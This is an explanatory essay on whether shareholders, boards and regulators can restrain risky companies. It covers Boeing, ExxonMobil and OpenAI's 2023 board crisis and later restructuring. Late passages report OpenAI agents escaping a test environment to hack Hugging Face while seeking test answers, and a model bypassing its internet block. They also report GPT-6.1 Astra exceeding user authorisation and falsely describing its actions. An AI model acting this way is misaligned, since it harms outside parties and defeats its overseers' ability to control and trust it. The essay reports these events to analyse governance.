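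Delaware may also have reasons to be lenient with directors. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) notes that other states have been trying to lure companies away by arguing that Delaware does not protect directors enough. Still, shareholder suits sometimes survive a motion to dismiss. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) describes an oversight suit that did so in September 2025.

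### Before a disaster and after one

Oversight suits do most of their good by frightening directors of other companies into acting before a disaster. Soon after the 2021 ruling, lawyers at Weil Gotshal were reminding boards to oversee their most important safety risks and to document that they had done so (*Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021). A board that follows this advice is more likely to hear about a dangerous design early, but it may also learn to produce an impressive paper trail without making its products safer. After Boeing's reforms, its directors heard far more about safety, but its factory still delivered a plane with bolts missing.

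A shareholder suit usually comes too late to prevent harm by the company being sued. Boeing's shareholders filed their first complaint of this kind more than a year after the Lion Air crash and eight months after the second crash. By the time the court approved the settlement in March 2022, the suit could only recover a little money for Boeing, reinforce its reforms and reveal what the board had done.

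Shareholders may learn less from future suits. According to Debevoise, Delaware's 2025 changes to the law on records requests make formal board papers especially important. Some of the best evidence of what Boeing's directors knew came from emails between Collins and Calhoun, which were not formal board papers. If shareholders can no longer get such messages, bad faith will be even harder to prove.

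An oversight suit over AI safety would face the same obstacles, if the developer's rules let ordinary shareholders bring one. Safety is arguably as essential to a frontier AI developer as to an aircraft maker, so a board that never discussed it would be vulnerable. A board with a safety committee and regular reports would be much better protected, even if it heard about serious dangers and chose to release a model anyway.

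The duty is also weaker where there is less regulation. Zurn distinguished between breaking the law, which directors may never knowingly allow, and taking business risks, which courts mostly leave to them. She gave the example of how much a company should spend to protect itself from criminals, which is a business decision unless a law sets a standard. Such decisions could include how well an AI developer guards its most dangerous models against theft. If lawmakers relied on shareholders instead of setting safety rules, directors would have fewer legal obligations to oversee, and shareholders would find it harder to hold them to account.

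## Owners of the whole market, from ExxonMobil to AI

Boeing's crashes cost its shareholders money because Boeing's shares lost value. Some investors also lose when one company damages others. An index fund that tracks the broad market owns a piece of nearly every listed company. If a chemical company pollutes a river and a brewer downstream has to pay for cleaner water, a fund that owns both shares the brewer's loss. Several legal scholars argue that these diversified owners have a financial reason to restrain harmful companies, even when the harm is profitable for the company that causes it. Their argument is the best reply to the problem of public harm, because this incentive can work even if no court or regulator makes the polluter pay.

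### Why one company's harm can matter to a fund

In *Externalities and the Common Owner*, Condon (2021) argues that a diversified owner should want to stop a harm when doing so would cost the owner less than it would save across everything it owns. Condon imagines BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, forcing the oil companies ExxonMobil and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40%. If each company's shares fell by 20%, BlackRock would lose $6.3 billion. Under a standard climate model, the cut would spare BlackRock's portfolio an estimated $9.7 billion of damage, for a net gain of $3.4 billion.

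Condon calls this an oversimplification. Gordon (2022), in *Systematic Stewardship*, cites an objection from law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock that other producers, including state-owned ones, may sell the oil ExxonMobil stops selling. BlackRock would then take the loss and get little of the benefit.

Gordon's own argument starts from the risks that an index fund cannot avoid. A fund that owns every fast-food chain gains little when Burger King improves, because most of the new customers come from McDonald's. The fund's returns depend much more on dangers that hit the whole market at once, such as climate change, financial crises and perhaps social unrest. Gordon concludes that such a fund should use its votes to reduce those dangers, even at some cost to a single company.

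For example, an activist investor who owns shares in one large bank may press it to take more risk, which raises the bank's expected profits but endangers the rest of the economy. Gordon thinks an index fund should back the bank's managers against the activist, but institutional investors did little of this before 2008.

No oil company can change the climate much on its own, but a serious accident at one AI developer might damage the whole market, as the failure of one bank, Lehman Brothers, did. Restraining a single developer could therefore be worth a fund's effort, unless a rival built the same system a few months later.

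Gordon doesn't expect index funds to lead many campaigns. They compete by charging tiny fees, so they can't afford to study each company closely, and a political backlash is likely if they use their power aggressively. Gordon mostly wants them to wait for smaller activists to put a question to the vote. This works less well for banks, where the activists tend to want more risk, so Gordon says funds should watch banks more closely themselves. The same may be true of AI, since an activist who owns shares in only one developer has little reason to ask it to slow down.

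### The hypothetical developer with a diversified owner

Suppose a fund owns 5% of every listed company, including the hypothetical $100 billion AI developer. The developer's owners expected to gain $4.1 billion from moving faster, after allowing for the 0.9% added risk of a $2 trillion disaster. The fund's share of that gain is $205 million.

The fund must then subtract its share of the expected damage to other listed companies. If the disaster would cost them D in total, the fund's expected result is

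5% × ($4.1 billion − 0.9% × D)

| Damage to other listed companies (D) | Fund's expected gain from the developer | Fund's expected loss on other companies | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $205 million | $225 million | −$20 million |
| $400 billion | $205 million | $180 million | +$25 million |

The fund opposes the faster course only if D is more than about $456 billion. This threshold does not depend on the size of the fund's holding, so a fund that owned 1% of every company would reach the same decision.

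Even when the fund opposes the plan, it has little reason to fight it. The fund expects to lose $20 million, so it should not spend more than that on stopping the plan. Society as a whole expects to lose $13 billion, 650 times as much. When D is $500 billion, another $1.4 trillion of the damage falls on people, governments and unlisted businesses. The fund's calculation leaves out harm that never affects share prices, so the fund would make the same choice if that $1.4 trillion were $14 trillion.

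The result also depends on the source of the $5 billion the developer gains by moving faster. If the developer took it from a listed rival, the fund would gain nothing from the extra speed and would expect to lose $270 million when D is $500 billion. Diversified owners therefore have good reason to dislike a race in which developers compete for the same customers. But faster AI could also raise profits at other companies the fund owns, such as chip makers and banks. If it added $2 billion to those profits, the fund's share would be $100 million, which would turn the $20 million loss into an $80 million gain.

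*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) asserts that investors in AI "have priced speed, not risk". The paper makes this claim in passing, without evidence from share prices, but one would expect such pricing if most investors thought the gains would reach their portfolios and the harm would not.

### What a diversified owner leaves out

Tallarita (2023), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, doubts that index funds will do much about climate change, and several of the reasons apply to AI. One is that large companies can protect themselves without protecting anyone else. For example, a company that moves its offices away from a flooding coast saves its shareholders money but does not protect the people who live there.

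The companies in an index also do most of their business in rich countries. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people but provided only 8% of the revenue of companies in BlackRock's thirty largest exchange-traded funds. Index returns also don't include the money a pensioner loses to a scammer using a cloned voice. Giving more people a stake in AI developers, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed, would make the owners account for more of those people's interests.

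Investors also give little weight to the distant future. Tallarita considers a fund that owns 1% of the world economy and could prevent $1 trillion of climate damage in 2150. If the fund discounted future money at 2% a year, as most climate experts recommend, it would pay up to $809 million in 2023 to prevent the damage. At 7%, the stock market's usual rate, it would pay up to about $2 million. This objection is much weaker for a near danger. Discounting reduces a loss five years away by about 9% at the lower rate and 29% at the higher one, so impatience alone would not make investors ignore an AI disaster they expected soon.

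Index funds cannot influence every company. The number of listed American companies fell from 7,576 in 1997 to 3,613 in 2018, and by 2019 listed companies produced only about a quarter of the country's output. Many listed companies also have a dominant shareholder. In a broad world index, companies with an insider who owned more than 20% of the shares made up 61% of the value of all coal, oil and gas companies. These insiders often have much of their wealth in one company, so they have little reason to sacrifice its profits for the rest of the market. Index funds have no vote at an AI developer that has not listed its shares, and they can have little influence at a listed developer if its founders control the votes.

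Index fund managers also face conflicts among their own customers. BlackRock runs both broad funds and a fund of growth stocks that had about 46% of its money in technology services and electronics when Tallarita checked. Slowing AI development might protect investors in the broad funds but cost investors in the growth fund money, and BlackRock owes a duty to both. Tallarita estimated that many of the index funds with the largest holdings in ExxonMobil would lose from a climate measure that hurt oil companies but helped the stock market as a whole.

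Gordon had already acknowledged some of these limits, including that much of the economy is private and that people have interests beyond their portfolios. Replying to Kahan and Rock, Gordon (2023) also conceded that politics and present institutions restrict what large funds can do, but maintained that law and practice had already moved beyond looking at one company at a time. More fundamentally, *Universal Owners and Climate Change* (Gosling, 2024) argues that it is uncertain whether limiting warming to 1.5°C, the goal many investors have adopted, would be best for a diversified portfolio.

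Tallarita also worries that relying on index funds could do harm, because voters who believe the funds are dealing with climate change may be less willing to accept costly regulation.

### Engine No. 1 against ExxonMobil

In 2021 the largest index fund managers helped remove directors of ExxonMobil in a contest over climate strategy. The company was already unpopular with investors. Its shares had fallen 41% in 2020, and it had reported its first annual loss in decades. According to NYU Stern's *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil* (2021), the company planned to put only 2.4% of its capital spending over five years into hydrogen and carbon capture. Until 2021 it also did not let shareholders meet its independent directors.

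Engine No. 1, a small hedge fund that owned 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, nominated four directors. It argued that the company was spending heavily on projects that would pay off only if demand for oil and gas stayed high for decades. Bloomberg's *Exxon CEO Is Dealt Stinging Setback at Hands of New Activist* (2021) reports that ExxonMobil refused to meet the nominees. Its chief executive, Darren Woods, told shareholders that electing them would "jeopardize your dividend".

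Three of Engine No. 1's four nominees won seats on ExxonMobil's twelve-member board. Stronski and Grossman (2021) note in *What the Exxon Mobil Shareholder Votes Mean* that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index fund managers, each backed at least two of the nominees. So did big public pension funds in California and New York. Individual investors, who usually side with management, reportedly owned 40% of the company, so Engine No. 1 needed these institutions' votes.

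Engine No. 1 reportedly spent $30 million on the campaign, which helps explain why such contests are rare. With a 0.02% stake, the fund would recover that sum through its shares only if ExxonMobil's value rose by $150 billion.

It is harder to tell whether the index funds were protecting their whole portfolios. According to ThinkAdvisor's *BlackRock and Vanguard Played Key Roles in Exxon's Shareholder Proxy Vote* (2021), BlackRock wanted ExxonMobil to reduce the effect of climate risk on "long-term shareholder value". Vanguard cited the board's lack of energy experience, doubts about its independence and a climate strategy out of line with competitors and public policy. These are mostly concerns about ExxonMobil's own prospects. BlackRock also voted to keep Woods on the board.

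Condon warns that investors may present a vote as good for the company when they are really trying to help their other holdings, so their stated reasons do not settle what their motive was. But the funds did not have to choose between these aims in the ExxonMobil contest, because Engine No. 1 promised better returns at the company as well as progress on climate. Tallarita adds that when investors prepare a company for future climate laws, they are protecting that company's profits as ordinary shareholders would, and the pressure to do so comes from the regulation they expect.

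Later votes provide a better test. According to ESG Today's *BlackRock Supports Fewer Climate Resolutions at Exxon, Chevron*, BlackRock thought ExxonMobil could disclose more about how a rapid move away from fossil fuels would affect its finances. But it voted against a proposal that the company reduce its emissions and its sales of oil and gas. An investor who cared only about ExxonMobil's profits would probably have voted the same way. A diversified investor might have too, if it expected other producers to replace the lost oil.

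### What the new directors changed

The campaign did have some effect. Charlie Penner, who led it, reviewed the results a year later in Inside Climate News' *The Activist Investor Who Shook Up the Board at ExxonMobil*. ExxonMobil had planned to raise production by 25% but was holding it steady. It had begun to disclose the emissions from customers burning its products and had promised larger cuts in its own emissions. Penner called the disclosures and emissions targets low-hanging fruit and thought it was too early to judge the campaign.

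Andrew Logan of Ceres, an investor network, was more positive. He told Sustainable Investor that the new board had made a material difference at a company that had refused for twenty years to set even a simple emissions target. ExxonMobil had since promised net zero emissions by 2030 from operations it ran in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region in Texas and New Mexico, and had hired senior managers from outside.

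Then the price of oil rose, and ExxonMobil expanded. *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that ExxonMobil completed a $60 billion purchase of Pioneer, another oil producer, in May 2024. ExxonMobil's output in the Permian Basin had grown from 500,000 barrels a day at the time of the contest to 1.3 million, and the company expected to reach 2 million in 2027. The three directors whom Engine No. 1 had nominated went along with the purchase. The company's promises for the region cover emissions from drilling and its own energy use, but not the much larger emissions from burning what it sells.

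The purchase was at least partly consistent with the campaign's financial argument. The campaign had mainly objected to projects lasting decades. Penner favoured projects that start producing quickly and earn high returns, and said most of ExxonMobil's investments in the Permian Basin looked good by that standard. But the expansion was bad for the climate, and the new directors did not stop it. Penner did not claim that such campaigns could replace regulation, and noted that even perfect decisions by every major oil company would cover only about 15% of the world's oil and gas supply.

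### ExxonMobil sues its shareholders

In January 2024 ExxonMobil sued two investors, Arjuna Capital and the Dutch group Follow This, over their proposal that the company cut emissions faster, including those from its customers. Companies that want to leave a proposal off the ballot usually go first to the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, but ExxonMobil went straight to a federal court in Texas.

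The investors withdrew the proposal and promised not to file it again, but ExxonMobil refused to drop the case, as Posner explains in *Court calls a halt to Exxon case against Arjuna*. The judge removed Follow This because the court had no jurisdiction over it, and let the case against Arjuna continue. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the judge dismissed that case in June, after Arjuna promised "unconditionally and irrevocably" never to submit another climate proposal to ExxonMobil's shareholders. The judge said the court "sympathizes with Exxon's predicament" (Rives, 2024).

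ExxonMobil therefore got most of what it wanted without winning in court. Business groups argued that the suit was needed to stop activists from flooding companies with ideological proposals. Mark van Baal, the founder of Follow This, told Bloomberg that withdrawing the proposal was the toughest decision in the group's history (*Exxon Case Dismissal Leaves Path for More Suits to Toss ESG Bids*). The suit matters for Gordon's argument because index funds that wait for smaller investors to raise an issue can't vote on it if those investors are afraid to file proposals.

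### Proposals on AI

In their proposals on AI, shareholders have asked for much less than Engine No. 1 did. They typically request a report or a board committee, and the company can ignore a proposal even if it passes. In 2024 Arjuna Capital asked Alphabet and Meta to report on the risks of misinformation from generative AI and on what they were doing about them. Each proposal won roughly 17% of the vote. At Amazon, a proposal for a board committee on AI risks won about 10%. That December, a proposal for Microsoft to report on how it obtains data to train its AI won more support, about 36%.

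The founders of Alphabet and Meta hold shares with ten votes each, which makes the vote totals there misleading. Mark Zuckerberg controlled about 61% of the votes at Meta, so the proposal would have failed even if every other shareholder had supported it. If Zuckerberg voted against it, as the board recommended, the proposal's 17% of the total was at least 43% of everyone else's votes. At Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin together controlled about 51%, the same calculation gives at least 35%. No founder has a majority at Amazon or Microsoft, so the proposals there failed because other investors did not support them.

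The large index fund managers have generally been reluctant to support such proposals. Vanguard said that in its 2024 season it backed none of about 400 environmental and social proposals at American companies, a category that normally includes proposals on AI. BlackRock backed about 4% of such proposals worldwide in the year to June 2024. Both said many proposals were too prescriptive or asked for things companies were already doing. Those may be fair criticisms of particular proposals, but they give little sign that the managers were weighing the damage AI might do to their other holdings.

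### New rules for proposals

American rules let an investor who has held as little as $2,000 of a company's shares for three years put a proposal to its other shareholders. The company can leave the proposal out for certain reasons, for example if it concerns ordinary business decisions. Until late 2025, companies usually asked the SEC's staff whether it would object before leaving a proposal out.

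In February 2025 SEC staff withdrew guidance that had protected many shareholder proposals on issues with a broad effect on society. They now consider whether an issue is significant to the particular company. This test serves diversified owners poorly, because a danger to the rest of the market may matter little to the company that creates it.

That month the staff also warned investors who owned more than 5% of a company that they might have to make fuller disclosures if they pressured its managers, for instance by tying their votes for directors to a change of policy. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting companies while they studied the new guidance.

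In November 2025 the staff went further and said they would stop giving their view on most exclusions until the end of September 2026. A company still had to notify them and explain its reasons, but it could largely decide for itself whether to exclude a proposal. The staff would still consider the argument that state law does not allow a proposal. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, had suggested a month earlier that Delaware law might not allow non-binding proposals, which would rule out most of those on AI.

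If a company leaves out an investor's proposal, the investor can still sue, but a lawsuit costs far more than filing a proposal. Small investors like Arjuna may decide that suing isn't worth the money. The largest index fund managers could easily afford to sue, but they have generally left filing proposals to others.

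## OpenAI's investors and its board since 2023

Index funds can vote at nearly every listed company but seldom use their votes to restrain one. In 2023, by contrast, investors in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had no vote on who ran the company, and the directors who made that decision owed them no legal duty. Yet when those directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, he returned within five days and most of them left the board.

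### A board with no duty to investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise money, with a cap on what investors could earn. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and doubted that it was "terribly constraining". Her email is among more than 200 documents that GeekWire, a technology news site, examined from a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk. Musk's lawyers chose these documents to support his case, so they are only part of the record.

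OpenAI's non-profit board controlled the for-profit arm. Most directors were independent and held no shares, and their job was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefited all of humanity. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, explained that the directors did not need the consent of any investor, even Microsoft, to fire Altman. Microsoft invested $13 billion over five years, according to Courthouse News, but had no seat on the board. It could block mergers and changes to OpenAI's structure, but not the dismissal of a chief executive.

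Microsoft had some influence over how fast OpenAI turned its research into products. Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, testified that the company's most-cited goal in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told her that OpenAI needed to reach it to keep Microsoft investing. In January 2023 Altman asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, when to start charging for ChatGPT, and Nadella said sooner was better. Altman already hoped to start that month, so the reply probably changed little.

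### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November 2023, four directors dismissed Altman: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Nadella learned of the dismissal 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. The four directors also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board, and he resigned from the company that day.

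Microsoft's most useful leverage was its ability to hire everyone who wanted to leave OpenAI. By Saturday evening it had prepared a subsidiary that it could register on Monday morning, and on Sunday night Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and members of his team. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff and matching their pay and promised shares would cost about $25 billion. Nadella later testified that the worst outcome would have been for them to join a competitor. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft's cloud computing. Kahn (2023), in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI*, concluded that Nadella had the decisive advantage, although some people had criticised him for not securing a board seat.

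OODA Loop reports that more than 90% of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit, which could have left the company with little more than its name and software. Many had a lot of money at stake. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale would probably have fallen through if most of the staff had left. But many employees were also loyal to Altman, and the board had told them little about why it had dismissed him. It is therefore unclear from the threat how many would have made it without shares to sell. Sutskever, who changed sides and signed the staff's letter, later testified that he had not been worried about losing his own shares.

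Venture investors had less power than Microsoft. They lobbied for Altman's return, and some looked into suing the board, but they had invested on terms that put OpenAI's mission ahead of their profits. In practice, they could put pressure on the board through the share sale and by offering to fund a new company for Altman.

The directors could resist pressure to reinstate Altman only if they were willing to lose the company. According to a partial *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission, but Sutskever disagreed. The board also briefly discussed merging with Anthropic, a rival developer, which would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended.

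By Tuesday, Altman was texting Microsoft's executives about possible new directors. GeekWire reports that Nadella objected to two candidates because of their ties to competitors. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, was too risky, but Summers joined the board anyway. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella had suggested had a background in safety, Nadella said he hadn't thought safety was the problem.

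OpenAI announced Altman's return that night. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. California Insider quotes Altman as saying later that the board had the legal power to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure.

Investors can clearly act quickly when a decision threatens the value of what they own. In November 2023, OpenAI's investors helped to bring back the chief executive they had backed, and Microsoft helped to replace most of the board in less than a week even though it had no vote. Boeing's shareholders could vote on its directors, but they re-elected all of them after two crashes.

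### The board's reason, and what is disputed

In its announcement of the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the board to do its job. The board did not accuse him of releasing a dangerous product or moving too fast.

The main document behind the decision was a 52-page memo Sutskever wrote for the independent directors. It accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, but waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman. Murati supplied most of the memo's screenshots, and Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people involved. In his deposition, he called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

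Other witnesses at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit supported the complaint about Altman's candour. Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). McCauley testified that directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman said there had been misunderstandings and that he had not been trying to deceive the board (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

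Toner and McCauley also testified that they learned of ChatGPT's release in 2022 from social media. Altman said the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but acknowledged that he had probably not emailed the directors about the release. His later defenders on the board pointed out that the underlying model had been available for more than eight months.

The allegation closest to a safety dispute concerned a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyers argued that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely said that it didn't need one. Sutskever had included the matter in his memo, relying on Murati. He said under oath that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

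Meyer (2023) noted in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* that Altman would face an internal investigation of his conduct on his return. Two of the new directors, Summers and Bret Taylor, oversaw it and hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The firm found that Altman's dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Altman had helped choose the two directors, which is a reason for some caution about the findings, although Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence.

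WilmerHale's finding is consistent with what the old board said in public. But directors who cannot trust the chief executive cannot oversee safety, because they depend on him for much of what they know. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as the stakes for safety were about to rise. So investors and staff overturned a decision about honesty that affected safety indirectly. If the board had halted a dangerous model and published its evidence, more of the staff might have supported it. The events of 2023 are much weaker evidence about what investors would do in that case.

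### The foundation and the company after 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer control. According to The Elysian, critics objected that this legal form does not hold a company accountable for its effect on society, and that OpenAI might answer to investors such as SoftBank instead. In April 2025 a group that included former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep the non-profit in control. The next month OpenAI agreed to leave the non-profit in control.

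Investors had considerable influence over the restructuring. A funding round led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the restructuring by the end of 2025, which it could not do without Microsoft's approval. When the restructuring closed in October 2025, Microsoft held 27% of the company. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26%, plus a right to more shares if the company's value rose enough. Although a minority shareholder, the foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

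The two attorneys general set conditions before they let the deal go ahead:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, and can halt the release of a model.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the head of that committee, must not sit on the company's board.
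- The company must notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

The first of these removes a public benefit corporation's usual freedom to balance purpose against profit, at least for safety. The third responds to the overlap between the two boards. When the deal closed, every foundation director, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, except Zico Kolter, who headed the safety committee. Directors who approve a risky plan at the company are unlikely to object to it as foundation directors. Two separate directors can object but cannot outvote the rest.

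The foundation's stake in OpenAI now also gives it a financial reason to dislike delays. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers valued that stake at $200 billion, a little under a quarter of the company's $852 billion value as reported in KTVU's *Live updates*. If postponing a model lowered the company's value by 5%, the foundation would lose about $10 billion that it could have spent on its charitable work. The old board's independent directors had much less reason to think about the share price.

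The restructuring also ended the board's power to cut off Microsoft's access to future models by declaring that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence. An independent panel must now make that declaration, and Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's technology through 2032 whatever the panel decides.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk that the non-profit had given up significant value in 2023 and 2025 without properly assessing what it got in return. Musk's lawyers had paid him at least $300,000. OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether there was any part of its mission the non-profit could not afford, and Schizer answered that it could have had more money. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims.

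### Toner and McCauley's argument

In May 2024 Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves and that governments must regulate them. Business Insider reports that they stood by their decision to remove Altman. *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (Anderson, 2024) describes their concern about how profit incentives shape AI companies' behaviour.

The board's experience supports the argument because OpenAI had gone further than most companies to protect its directors from investors. The independent directors held no shares, owed investors no duty and had full legal power over the chief executive. If these protections were not enough, a board elected by shareholders is unlikely to do better when safety and profit conflict.

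Taylor and Summers rejected the two former directors' account, writing that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact. Another objection is that a more skilful board might have won. Sutskever blamed inexperience, and Nadella called the board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city". Directors who had explained themselves to the staff and prepared a respected successor would have had a better chance.

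But even a skilful board can't stop its researchers from moving to a company that will let them continue their work. A regulator can stop the work itself, at least within its own country, because its rules also bind the new employer. If a government had forbidden a particular kind of training in 2023, Microsoft's offer of jobs would not have let anyone continue it. The government would still need accurate information, as the failures over DuPont and Boeing showed. Toner has recommended that companies report AI incidents, much as airlines do after a crash.

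### Pauses and a shelved model in 2026

OpenAI has recently slowed its own work several times, which is the best evidence against Toner and McCauley's argument. In July 2026, its AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). The agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded to the hack. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The company cited both the hack and early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's safety rules. It also expanded its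 monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the monitored models.

On 20 September a research model in training bypassed the block on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that an alert reached OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the run. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

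In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and gave false accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

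These measures were expensive, and OpenAI's competitors kept going. Anthropic launched a new model the day news of the shelving broke. It is harder to tell who was responsible for OpenAI's restraint.

The two incidents prompted the pauses, which executives and safety staff then explained and defended. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* quotes Mia Glaese, a research head, as saying that the company would meet higher safety standards even when they slowed its development. In September Altman said that pacing the development of frontier AI had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. None of this shows who first proposed each measure, or whether staff had to push executives to adopt it.

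Fear of government action may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Florida's attorney general had sued the company in June and later asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that a Senate subcommittee was due to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents the same week as the decision. The timing is consistent with government influence, but OpenAI attributed the decision to its own standards, and the public record does not show whether the lawsuit or the hearing affected it.

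There is no public evidence that investors asked for any of these measures or tried to prevent them. Their money probably made restraint easier, because the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026 was enough to cover about three years of losses at the 2025 rate of $39 billion a year.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also made business sense, because a model that exceeds its instructions and lies about its work could drive away customers. The training pauses are better evidence of concern for outsiders, because Hugging Face was a victim rather than a customer. But OpenAI was also protecting itself, since another hack could have brought lawsuits and stricter laws.

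OpenAI has since made its rules stricter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model must pass one safety review before staff can use it for practical work and another before public release. The foundation's safety committee may oversee these decisions, but OpenAI has not said that the committee ordered either pause or the shelving. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It concedes that such documents are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. A nuclear operator also has to satisfy a regulator that can close its plant, whereas OpenAI mostly judges whether it has met its own rules.

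### The listing put off to 2027

OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to go public but now plans to wait until 2027. Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) reports that in September Altman gave safety and alignment work as the reason. In the same interview, he said it was unacceptable to take something like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade. Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026) reports that Altman did not blame the markets.

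Safety is unlikely to be the whole reason OpenAI delayed its listing, because the company was already leaning towards 2027 in June, before the Hugging Face hack. The hack may have strengthened the case for waiting. The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion, up from $730 billion. Advisers had warned that markets were volatile and that SpaceX's shares had fallen after its listing. In August OpenAI's finance chief told staff that it would be a public company in 2027, or possibly earlier if business went well.

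The delay to OpenAI's IPO suited some investors better than others. SoftBank had been counting on a quick listing, and its shares fell 13% in a day on the June reports. Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026) explains that other investors like to buy in before a company reaches the stock market because they can make more money that way. Staying private also means that OpenAI does not have to report constantly to public shareholders. That may make it easier to pause training without alarming the market, but it leaves outsiders with less information about the risks OpenAI is taking.

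## Anthropic and SpaceX as listed companies

While OpenAI put off its listing, two other frontier AI developers sold shares to the public. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns Elon Musk's AI developer xAI, listed in June 2026. According to Deminor's *How SpaceX's IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders*, it sold about 556 million shares at $135 each, raising $75 billion at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, listed on 19 November. Hindustan Times reports that the company raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, and that its market value reached around $2 trillion on the first day of trading.

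Investors in both companies can now sell whenever the market is open, so bad news about safety could lower the share price within minutes. But neither company gave its new shareholders enough votes to overrule the people in charge.

### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate the right to profits from the right to make decisions. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes the rights that come with each class.

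| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company run by the seven co-founders | A single share with 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None on ordinary matters | Yes |
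| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on a few special matters | No |

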